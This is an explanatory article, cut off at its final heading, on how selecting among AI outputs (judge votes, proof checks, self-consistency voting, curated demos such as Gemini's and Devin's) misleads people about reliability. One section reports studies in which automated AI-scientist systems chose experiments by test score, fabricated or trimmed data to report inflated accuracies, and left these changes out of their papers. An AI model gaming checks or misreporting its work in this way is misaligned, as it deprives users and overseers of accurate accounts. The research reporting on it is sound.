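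Mixing models from different companies may not be enough to make their judgments independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and found that together they were equivalent to two independent votes. The result applies only to those judges and the set of language questions used. Training differences still matter somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their random training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24.

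An average also can't show where another check would be most useful. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* points out that an extra signal may help mostly on a small group of questions, such as those where the judges are closely split. For the rent report, adding up the arrears in a spreadsheet might help more than a tenth judge, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on a language model's judgment of what is plausible.

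### Proof checkers

If f is zero, the formula gives 100% for any c above zero. A passing proof is then as trustworthy from a model that finds a correct proof once in a million attempts as from one that succeeds every time. Retrying until a proof passes doesn't make that proof less reliable, and a low t only increases the number of attempts needed.

Formal proof checkers come closest to this. In Lean, the one most widely used in recent AI mathematics, the author writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

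In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Few people could read that much code in a lifetime, and false proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, so c for a random claimed proof is tiny. But confirmation took about a day. *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rebuilt the proof on his own computer and rechecked it with Lean's kernel and only its three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software and its main library of mathematics, then declared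 both the statement and the proof correct, according to *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026).

The number of earlier failed attempts doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. The same goes for OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, which Scientific American reported was also checked in Lean.

Lean lets an author add axioms or leave a step open with the placeholder "sorry", and a proof that relies on either may prove nothing. Lean's kernel also can't check whether the formal statement means what its English description suggests. If an agent may rewrite the statement as well as the proof, a long enough search could produce a version that is easy to prove because it leaves out the hard part. Accepting that proof would be correct for the formal statement but a false positive for the claim the user cares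 about. A long search doesn't create this risk if people have read the statement and the agent can't change it.

When correct attempts are extremely rare, the checker also has to be extremely accurate. If one attempt in a million were a correct proof and the checker accepted one in a million wrong proofs, about half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. This is a good reason to keep the kernel small and to have other people rerun the check on their own machines.

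A verified proof is still little evidence of how often a model succeeds. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a project in which an AI system went through 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions. After human experts evaluated the output, 13 problems counted as addressed. Five had apparently new solutions, and for the other eight the system had found solutions already in the literature. Someone who hears only about the five new solutions doesn't learn that the system went through 700 problems, though the five are just as correct. The experts were judging arguments in ordinary language, and the survey warns that expert review and a kernel check support different claims.

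### AI scientists that choose by test score

A proof checker can't verify most research. An agent that runs machine-learning experiments gets back a score, such as 83% accuracy, and may keep trying until the score is good. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can take a project from first idea to finished paper without human help.

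Machine-learning researchers split their data into three parts. They fit a method on the training set, choose between versions with the validation set, and use the test set once at the end to estimate how the chosen version will do on new data. If a researcher uses the test set to choose, the winning score will be too high for the same reason that a best-of-n score is.

To test whether the systems chose in this way, Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have met in training. The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidate experiments that ranked clearly from best to worst on the training, validation and test data. They then swapped the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result and vice versa. Each system chose among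 the original five and among the altered five, ten times per project.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores swapped | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

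A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates both times. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate about half the time when that candidate's test score looked best. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

The swap shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflates the results of a normal project, where the three scores mostly agree. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and their test scores vary independently. The highest of the five scores will be about 0.5 points too high on a test set of 10,000 examples, the size used here, and about 5 points too high on a set of 100. The error grows as the system tries more methods, and these systems can run experiments far faster than people can.

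In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which should have held accuracy to about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% or more in four of its twenty runs, after using only part of the supplied data or making up its own. Changing the data this way resembles a coding agent editing its tests to make them pass. Some of the finished papers didn't mention the change.

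The systems also chose benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in odd ways. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth when the prompt listed the best earlier score on each benchmark, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked the measure of accuracy that made its results look best, although the order of the measures in the prompt affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported.

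To test whether a reviewer could spot these flaws, the researchers had a Gemini model audit 200 projects for each of four: a poor choice of benchmark, leaked test data, misuse of accuracy measures, and selection by test score. Half of each set had the flaw. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

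From papers alone, the auditor flagged 47% of flawed projects and 44% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so its warning was almost no evidence of a flaw. With logs and code, it flagged 78% of flawed projects and 30% of sound ones, a ratio of 2.6. For selection by test score, the ratio rose from 1.3 to 2.5. The logs list experiments that the paper leaves out, so the auditor could compare what the system ran with what it reported.

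Even then the auditor missed a third of the projects that had selected by test score. Its false alarms would also burden a journal whose submissions are mostly sound. If one paper in ten had a flaw, only about 22% of the papers it flagged would be flawed, by the same formula that applies to a passing program. The 74% may also be too high, because the researchers planted some flaws by hand, including the leaks of test data, and edited the logs to match. A stronger model might do better with the same logs, but it would have the same difficulty with a paper that leaves out the failed experiments.

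## When agreement among samples is evidence

A program can also choose among samples by counting how often each answer appears. Suppose the legal advice app asks the model about the tenant's clause eleven times and shows the most common answer. The tenant still sees one answer out of eleven, but this time the hidden answers helped determine which one the app showed.

With the rates used earlier, the model answers yes in 80% of attempts if the clause is invalid and in 30% if it is valid. The majority answer among eleven samples is then yes 98.8% of the time for an invalid clause and 7.8% of the time for a valid one. A majority yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 12.6, compared with 2.67 for a yes from a single sample. If the tenant instead forwarded a yes whenever at least one of the eleven samples was a yes, the ratio would be 1.02.

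The vote does better because the app fixes the rule before any answers come in and counts the noes too. A tenant picking a favourite answer needs only one yes, while the vote needs six. But these figures again assume that samples are independent given the truth, so they overstate the evidence.

### How self-consistency works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this kind of vote. It has three steps:

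1. The program prompts the model to write out its reasoning before the final answer.
2. It draws many samples (40 in the main experiments) at a temperature high enough for the reasoning to vary.
3. It extracts the final answer from each sample, ignores the reasoning and returns the answer with the most votes.

The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model picked the most likely token at each step, it answered 40. Two of its random samples reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

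On a set of school maths problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The smallest model improved much less, going from 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples. These results are dated, since the models were built before developers trained models to reason at length, but the method is still widely used.

Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Eleven drafts of a letter to a landlord would all be worded differently, so the program would first need a way to decide which of them agree.

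### Why the vote settles on the model's favourite answer

With enough samples, the model's most probable answer wins the vote. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) use the term "modal ceiling" for the share of questions on which that answer is right. Adding votes cannot raise accuracy above this ceiling in the long run.

The ceiling on voting accuracy can still be well above the accuracy of a single sample. Bay and Yearick analysed a public set of answers from a very small Llama model, with 256 attempts at each of 500 maths problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The vote was right 45% of the time and barely improved after 64 samples, although the right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems. More than half of the model's attempts were right on only 20% of the problems. On the other problems that the vote got right, the correct answer won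 without a majority because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong samples agree with each other. If the model is right in 40% of its attempts at such a question, the majority answer among five samples is right 32% of the time, and the majority answer among fifty-one is right only about 7% of the time.

This also limits what the landlord can learn from a vote. Suppose one in twenty valid clauses resembles a popular legal myth, and the model says yes to those every time. The ratio for a majority yes among eleven samples then falls from 12.6 to about 8. Without the myth, the ratio would grow without limit as the app drew more samples, but now it can never exceed 20, because the vote is always wrong on that 5% of valid clauses.

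Liu offers a way to find out whether voting will help with yes-or-no questions, using only two answers per question. A developer asks the model each question in a test set twice and checks both answers against the known one. If exactly one answer is right more than twice as often as both are wrong, a vote of three will be more accurate than a single answer, provided that the test set is large enough to measure those rates accurately. Of the two extreme cases with 60% accuracy described earlier, the model with a 60% chance on every question passes, because exactly one answer is right 48% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time. Its accuracy would approach 100% as more votes were added. The model that always gets the same questions right fails the test, and voting leaves its accuracy at 60%.

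### How many votes 64 samples are worth

The formula for the effective votes of a panel of judges also works for repeated samples from one model, where the result is called the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between two samples' results on the same question, with a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If n = 64 and ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is 64/19.9, or about 3.2. A thousand samples would raise it only to about 3.3, because it can't exceed 1/ρ.

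*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let s be the chance that a sample is right. Each score has a variance of s(1 − s), and each pair of different samples has a covariance of ρs(1 − s). The variance of the total adds up n of the variances and n(n − 1) of the covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of samples that are right:

s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

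With m independent samples, the variance would be s(1 − s)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size.

The formula comes from survey statistics. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* takes it from Leslie Kish's 1965 work, and Bay and Yearick credit both Kish and William Cochran. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from five of them than from five strangers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly concluded that sources with correlated errors are together worth a smaller number of independent sources.

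In the small Llama model's answers, Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.40 between attempts at the same problem, almost all of it because some problems were easy for the model and others were hard. Once they allowed for difficulty, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007. For any one question, 64 samples are therefore very nearly 64 independent draws, and they show accurately what the model usually says, but not whether it is wrong.

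In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this by simulation. For each question, they used other runs to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer, then drew independent votes at those rates. When a wrong answer had won the real vote, the simulated votes reproduced nearly all of the agreement for five open models. For GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to 93% of it on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition maths. Differences between runs could account for the rest.

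An effective sample size of 3.2 also doesn't mean that the vote is as accurate as a vote of about three independent samples. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses that idea as an approximation to predict that, for a model with an average accuracy of 70% and ρ = 0.3, a vote of 64 samples is right about 78% of the time, compared with over 99.9% if the samples were independent.

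Liu's formulas show how rough a guide the effective sample size is. For yes-or-no questions with the same average accuracy and the same correlation between samples, a majority vote over unlimited samples could have an accuracy anywhere from 41% to 99%. Suppose the model answers 41% of the questions correctly every time and is close to a coin toss on nearly all the others. If it is right slightly more than half the time on those near-toss-ups, the vote gets them all right, and if it is right slightly less than half the time, the vote gets them all wrong. The effective sample size is the same in both cases.

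### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often a model makes the same mistake every time. When a model's answer at temperature 0 was wrong, they drew fifteen more at a higher temperature and counted a "self-consistent error" if all sixteen meant the same thing. Across nine Llama and Qwen models, the larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may be ones that voting among samples can't correct.

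*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared agreement with accuracy on a larger scale. It used 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. On multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

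Ding's figures also show how much a reader should infer from high or low agreement. The table compares GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was told to reason before answering.

| GPQA results | Majority right overall | Right when at least 80% agree | Likelihood ratio of high agreement | Right when fewer agree | Likelihood ratio of lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no request for reasoning | 48% | 52% | 1.2 | 35% | 0.57 |
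| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 58% | 72% | 1.9 | 38% | 0.44 |

High agreement barely raised the odds that GPT-4.1's majority answer was right, while lower agreement cut them almost in half. This is partly because high agreement occurred on three-quarters of the questions, and a signal that common can't change the odds much on each one.

The 48% figure calls for some caution because the participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Some GPQA questions also seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong official answer. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions, and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the mini model's did but were no more accurate.

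A small check on newer models, using 48 questions and ten samples per question, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7's samples reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. For the less expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at high agreement was 20%. With so few questions and samples, the gap between the two models could be partly chance.

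Voting can lower accuracy on most of the questions in a test and still raise average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

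Both results can be true because the losses were mostly small and some of the gains were very large. If a model gets a question right in 15% of attempts and usually gives the same wrong answer, voting lowers its accuracy on that question by nearly 15 points. If it gets another question right in 40% of attempts and its mistakes are scattered across different wrong answers, voting can add almost 60 points. The share of questions that voting makes worse therefore mainly shows how often the model's most common answer is wrong, which happens often when a small model attempts questions this hard.

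Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to stop sampling. The program drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a vote among 64. With Qwen, this took 40 samples on average and was 36.8% accurate, almost the same as always using 64. But agreement didn't show which answers to trust. Llama's answers with the highest agreement were right 28.6% of the time, less often than its answers with the lowest agreement.

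### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often

Most current models reason before they answer, which makes them more accurate but might also make their mistakes more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested this on two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Each model's parameters were the same in both modes, which ruled out the differences in training that usually confound comparisons between reasoning models and other models.

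The study drew eight samples per question on five tests. Including four other models for comparison, it collected 74,944 samples. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated a collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

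Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with four giving 12 and two giving 15. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six gave the same answer and 0 if no two gave the same answer.

| Test | 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning off | Reasoning on | 32-billion-parameter model, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
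| AIME (competition maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. Many individual differences are uncertain, but ten rises out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent. Reasoning also left fewer questions with wrong answers, and those questions might have been unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the test on questions where both modes produced at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

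Even so, voting on MATH-500 captured about a quarter of the improvement that was still possible, both for models with reasoning and for those without it. Going from one sample to eight added 3.5 percentage points for models without reasoning and only 1.1 for models with it, but the reasoning models had less to gain because they were already close to 100%.

The overall harm was small because reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which the spread of wrong answers matters. If most of the samples are right, the vote is right however the mistakes are distributed. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the Qwen models got fewer than half of their samples right on 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it. On those questions, the vote was still right 14.4% of the time without reasoning and 9.8% with it. The lower rate with reasoning is what one would expect if concentrated errors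 hurt voting, but there were too few such questions to be sure.

Users of a reasoning model should therefore see fewer wrong answers, but several samples will more often agree on the wrong answers they do see.

### What disagreement reveals

Disagreement among samples can warn of error even when voting doesn't help. If a model gives five different dates for the same event, at least four are wrong. To measure disagreement among answers in full sentences, a program first has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed a measure called semantic entropy for this in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024.

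The program draws several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "You need to give two months' notice" and "the notice period is two months" would go together. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then in its simplest form

semantic entropy = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If six are "two months," three are "one month" and one is "three months," it is 0.90. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. A program can flag or withhold answers with high entropy.

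Tan and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers, using four models and two sets of factual questions. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

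The second result follows almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible, so it looks at least as safe as any correct answer. No measure based only on how much samples differ could detect these errors any better. Such a measure therefore works better overall when fewer of a model's mistakes are self-consistent. On MATH-500, Althoubi found that agreement among eight samples scored 0.92 to 0.96 for the Qwen models. On GPQA Diamond, it scored only 0.61 for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. About half of that model's correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which no measure of the model's confidence could have distinguished from its mistakes.

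Later methods use evidence beyond the wording of the samples. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity as it produced right and wrong answers. For self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.46 for semantic entropy. Adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer raised the score to 0.87. But these probes require labelled examples and access to the models' internals, which a chatbot's users don't have.

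### What a hidden vote count leaves out

If the legal advice app shows only the winning answer, the tenant can't tell a vote of 6 to 5 from a vote of 11 to 0. With the original rates and independent samples, a 7 to 4 vote for yes has a likelihood ratio of 6.4. A 6 to 5 vote for yes has a ratio of 0.68, which is slight evidence that the clause is valid, because the model would normally say yes about nine times out of eleven if the clause were invalid. A tenant who sees only the winning answer has to use the average ratio of 12.6 for both votes.

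By the same calculation, a vote of 11 to 0 has a ratio of over 48,000, which no one should believe. If one in twenty valid clauses always gets a yes because of the myth, the ratio drops to 1.7. A vote of 8 to 3 would then be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 63, because the three noes rule out a clause that always gets a yes. In practice, a model also answers many easy questions unanimously, so unanimity is usually stronger evidence than this. But its strength depends on how often the model is unanimously wrong, which the vote count doesn't show.

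The split also helps to separate easy questions from hard ones, which the majority's answer alone can't do. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates the difference for fourteen independent advisers. On a question that each adviser has an 89% chance of getting right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, and at least two advisers take each side in 47% of cases. If each adviser's chance is 51%, the majority is right only 53% of the time, and at least two advisers take each side in 99.8% of cases.

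Correlation between the advisers makes the split less informative. When the advisers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, all fourteen are wrong together on about one in 20 million questions. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5, all fourteen were wrong on about 1.5% of questions, and the share of questions with a visible split fell from 95% to 63%.

Other confidence signals don't seem to replace the vote count. Althoubi tried weighting votes by signals such as the length of the reasoning or the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, none reliably beat a plain vote. Combining six signals predicted correctness no better than agreement alone on tests that the combination hadn't been fitted to. An app that hides the vote count therefore hides one of the best easily obtained signals it has, although the count can't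 rule out a mistake that the samples share.

### Adding other models and other wordings

A second model could catch a mistake that the first one always makes, if it doesn't make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Ding found more overlap on multiple-choice questions, where there are fewer ways to be wrong. On the 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, compared with about 5 expected by chance. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 language questions and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Unanimity was still good evidence, since the panel as a whole was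 right only 72% of the time, but the best single judge did about as well as the panel.

The second model also has to be good enough. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, took votes among seven GPT-4o-mini samples on hard maths problems and replaced one sample with an answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One replacement can change the winner only when the top two answers are within two votes of each other. In those cases, the DeepSeek answer raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, while replacing the sample with another from GPT-4o-mini raised it by 4.5.

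But DeepSeek's model was also 22 points more accurate by itself, so the gain may have come from its ability rather than from its being a different model. When Shu swapped their roles and gave GPT-4o-mini one vote among DeepSeek's seven, accuracy in close cases fell by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. A weak model's wrong answer usually matched no other sample's, so it seldom changed the winner.

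Rewording the question adds less than one might expect if the new answers are just counted as extra votes. Wang and colleagues tried this with LaMDA, an older Google model, by putting the worked examples in its prompt into 40 different orders. When they took the model's most likely answer to each version and chose the most common one, its accuracy on school maths rose from 17.1% to 19.2%. It rose to 27.7% when they instead used 40 random samples from one prompt.

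Changing the question is a better test of whether the agreement depends on the question's content. Ding shuffled the options in 48 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The same option won in every order for only 35% of the questions. For many of the rest, the model's preference depended partly on where an option appeared. Drawing 50 samples in the original order would not have revealed this.

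Agreement is also weaker evidence when the answers come from the same chain of reasoning. To save computation, some programs interrupt a model repeatedly, ask for its current answer and stop the reasoning once several answers in a row match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this on 500 maths problems with a small reasoning model. The first answer to appear three times in a row was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the answer the model gave after finishing its reasoning. In a wider test with two models, rewording the request for the current answer during the first tenth of the reasoning changed the answer 54% of the time. Many of the early answers were placeholders that the model gave because the program had asked for one.

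## Demonstrations chosen by developers

A retry loop selects among attempts at one task. A company making a launch video can also choose the task, the wording of the prompt and what stays in the final cut. Suppose a travel company wants to show its agent booking a family holiday. The staff try twenty trips and choose Lisbon, which the agent handles well. The agent tends to forget the child's seat, so they add a reminder to the prompt. They record the booking a dozen times, keep the smoothest take and cut four minutes in which the agent searched the wrong dates.

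A viewer of the video doesn't learn how the agent copes with other trips, or how often it fails on the Lisbon trip. The reminder makes the staff's knowledge look like the agent's, and the cut hides a mistake in the successful take. A caption giving the number of takes would correct for the choice among takes, but not for the reminder or the cut.

### How a 5% success rate fills a showcase

If an agent completes a task in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95^n. That chance reaches 95% when n is at least log 0.05 / log 0.95, or about 58.4, so a developer willing to make 59 attempts has about a 95% chance of recording a success. The first success takes 20 attempts on average.

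| Success rate of one attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success | Average attempts to fill a showcase of six clips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 50% | 5 | 12 |
| 20% | 14 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 120 |
| 1% | 299 | 600 |

At ten minutes per attempt, the 90% agent takes a little over an hour to produce the six clips, and the 5% agent takes about 20 hours. Either way, the viewer sees six flawless clips. If the developer had to show the first attempt at each of the six tasks, the 5% agent would have a 1 in 64 million chance of producing a flawless showcase.

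The developer can also fill the showcase without repeating any task. If it runs 120 different tasks once each, with an average success rate of 5%, it can expect six successes and truthfully label every one "first try". A viewer needs to know how many failed tasks the developer left out as well as how many tries each clip took.

### Selection that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI introduced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 with eight sample texts. OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications* lists how many tries each sample took. Three came on the first try, one came on the second, and the others took 5, 10, 25 and 25, for a total of 70 tries. If OpenAI stopped at the first good text each time, about 11% of the tries succeeded. Even the chosen texts had flaws. A news story about unicorns, which took ten tries, described them as "four-horned".

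The counts also showed where the model was weak. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*. The Miley Cyrus sample took two tries and the *Lord of the Rings* sample took one, while an acceptance speech by a resurrected, robotic John F. Kennedy took 25.

OpenAI didn't say how many prompts it had tried. In a footnote, it admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" of the samples but called them "not too unrepresentative". Three months later the company released about 250,000 outputs for each model and sampling setting, so that other researchers could examine text that nobody had picked by hand.

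For the first DALL·E, which made pictures from captions, a second model called CLIP did most of the selecting. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the program drew 512 images for each caption, and CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a caption, picked the top 32 for display. People chose only the thumbnails and some standalone images. OpenAI acknowledged that CLIP's reranking could have "a dramatic impact" on quality. The paper published a month later, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), compared DALL·E with earlier systems using the single best of 512 images.

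Even if only one image in sixteen had fitted its caption, a perfect scorer could have filled all 32 places with good ones. Someone who generated a single image would then have got one that didn't fit 94% of the time. The announcement gave the selection rule but not the actual share of images that fitted their captions. OpenAI did warn that success fell sharply as captions mentioned more objects, and that rewording a caption often left no correct images.

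### Hidden prompts and edits

On 6 December 2023 Google released a video of its new model, Gemini. A person talks to Gemini while drawing, handling objects and doing magic tricks, and Gemini seems to watch and answer aloud. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* quotes a footnote in which Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers.

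Gemini had not been watching or listening. Google confirmed this to the broadcaster after a Bloomberg report, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Staff had filmed the scenes, then given Gemini still frames and typed prompts. Google had in fact published much of this on the day of the launch, in a blog post that far fewer people were likely to see than the video. Chen (2023), in *How it's Made*, listed prompts that gave Gemini considerable help:

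- To get Gemini to recognise rock, paper, scissors, the prompt added "Hint: it's a game."
- In the trick with a ball under one of three cups, the prompt set out a notation for the ball's position and worked through two swaps before asking about a third.
- In the video, Gemini appears to invent a geography game. The prompt had supplied the rules, along with examples of a right and a wrong guess.

Chen also wrote that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" when following the cups, but gave no success rate. An Ars Technica report, reposted by HITB (2023), described the video as successful responses edited together.

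Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference a few days later. "All the prompts and the model responses are real," she said (Fortune, 2023). Real prompts and responses can still give viewers the wrong idea of the task. Viewers thought Gemini was following live video, so a count of its failed attempts to solve puzzles from labelled stills wouldn't have helped them much.

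Three months later, the start-up Cognition launched Devin, a coding agent, with a set of short videos. In one, Devin appeared to do a paid job from Upwork, a site for freelancers. Wu (2024) wrote of such jobs in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin "could do those too!" Wu also reported there that Devin had repaired 13.86% of the real software faults in a random sample from a standard test. This was far better than earlier systems, but Devin still failed on about six faults in seven.

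Cognition said that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks", according to Futurism's *Blame Devin*. In April 2024 the software engineer Carl Brown compared Cognition's demonstration video with the client's job advertisement. The client had asked for instructions on running a computer-vision program on Amazon's cloud service, but Cognition left that request out of the prompt, and Devin wrote code instead. Brown also said that Devin had created some of the errors it was shown fixing, a criticism that TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* repeats.

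A team at the AI company Answer.AI then tested Devin for a month. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), they report 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results on 20 tasks. TweakTown's 85% failure rate counts the inconclusive results as failures. The 15% success rate is close to the figure from Cognition's own test, but with only 20 tasks, the true rate could plausibly have been from 3% to 38%.

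Two of the three successes were the team's first two tasks. If the team had stopped there, it could have published a glowing review without hiding any results. If the three successes had been spread at random across the 20 tasks, the chance of the first two tasks both succeeding would have been only 1.6%, so the early tasks may have been easier. But the team couldn't find any pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed.

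In a review eighteen months after Devin's launch, Cognition wrote that thousands of companies were using it and that it had merged hundreds of thousands of pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. That total doesn't show how many proposals the companies rejected, or how many tasks Devin gave up on before proposing anything.

### Ninety seconds from hundreds of clips

In March 2024 OpenAI showed several short films that artists had made with Sora, its video generator. The best known was *Air Head*, by the Toronto company Shy Kids. In a note in *Sora* (2024), OpenAI explains that the artists edited the videos and were free to modify Sora's output. Futurism reported that OpenAI had presented the film without such a disclaimer, so the company may have added the note later.

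OpenAI gave no figure for the unused footage, but Patrick Cederberg, one of the filmmakers, told fxguide (*Actually using SORA*, 2024) that the team had generated "hundreds" of clips, each 10 to 20 seconds long, for about a minute and a half of film. He guessed that the ratio of raw to finished footage was 300 to 1, but warned that his maths was bad. That ratio would require 7.5 hours of footage, or 1,350 to 2,700 clips. Between 300 and 600 clips averaging 15 seconds would give a ratio between 50 to 1 and 100 to 1.

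Film editors also throw away good shots that don't fit the story, so neither ratio is a failure rate. But many of the clips used in the film needed repairs. The balloon changed colour between shots or had a face on it, so the team recoloured it and painted out the faces. They removed unwanted strings, sped up clips that had come out in slow motion and sharpened the whole film with other software. Sora didn't produce the pan they wanted from the character's jeans up to the balloon, so they generated a tall image and moved the frame up it themselves.

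### Solved problems and the number attempted

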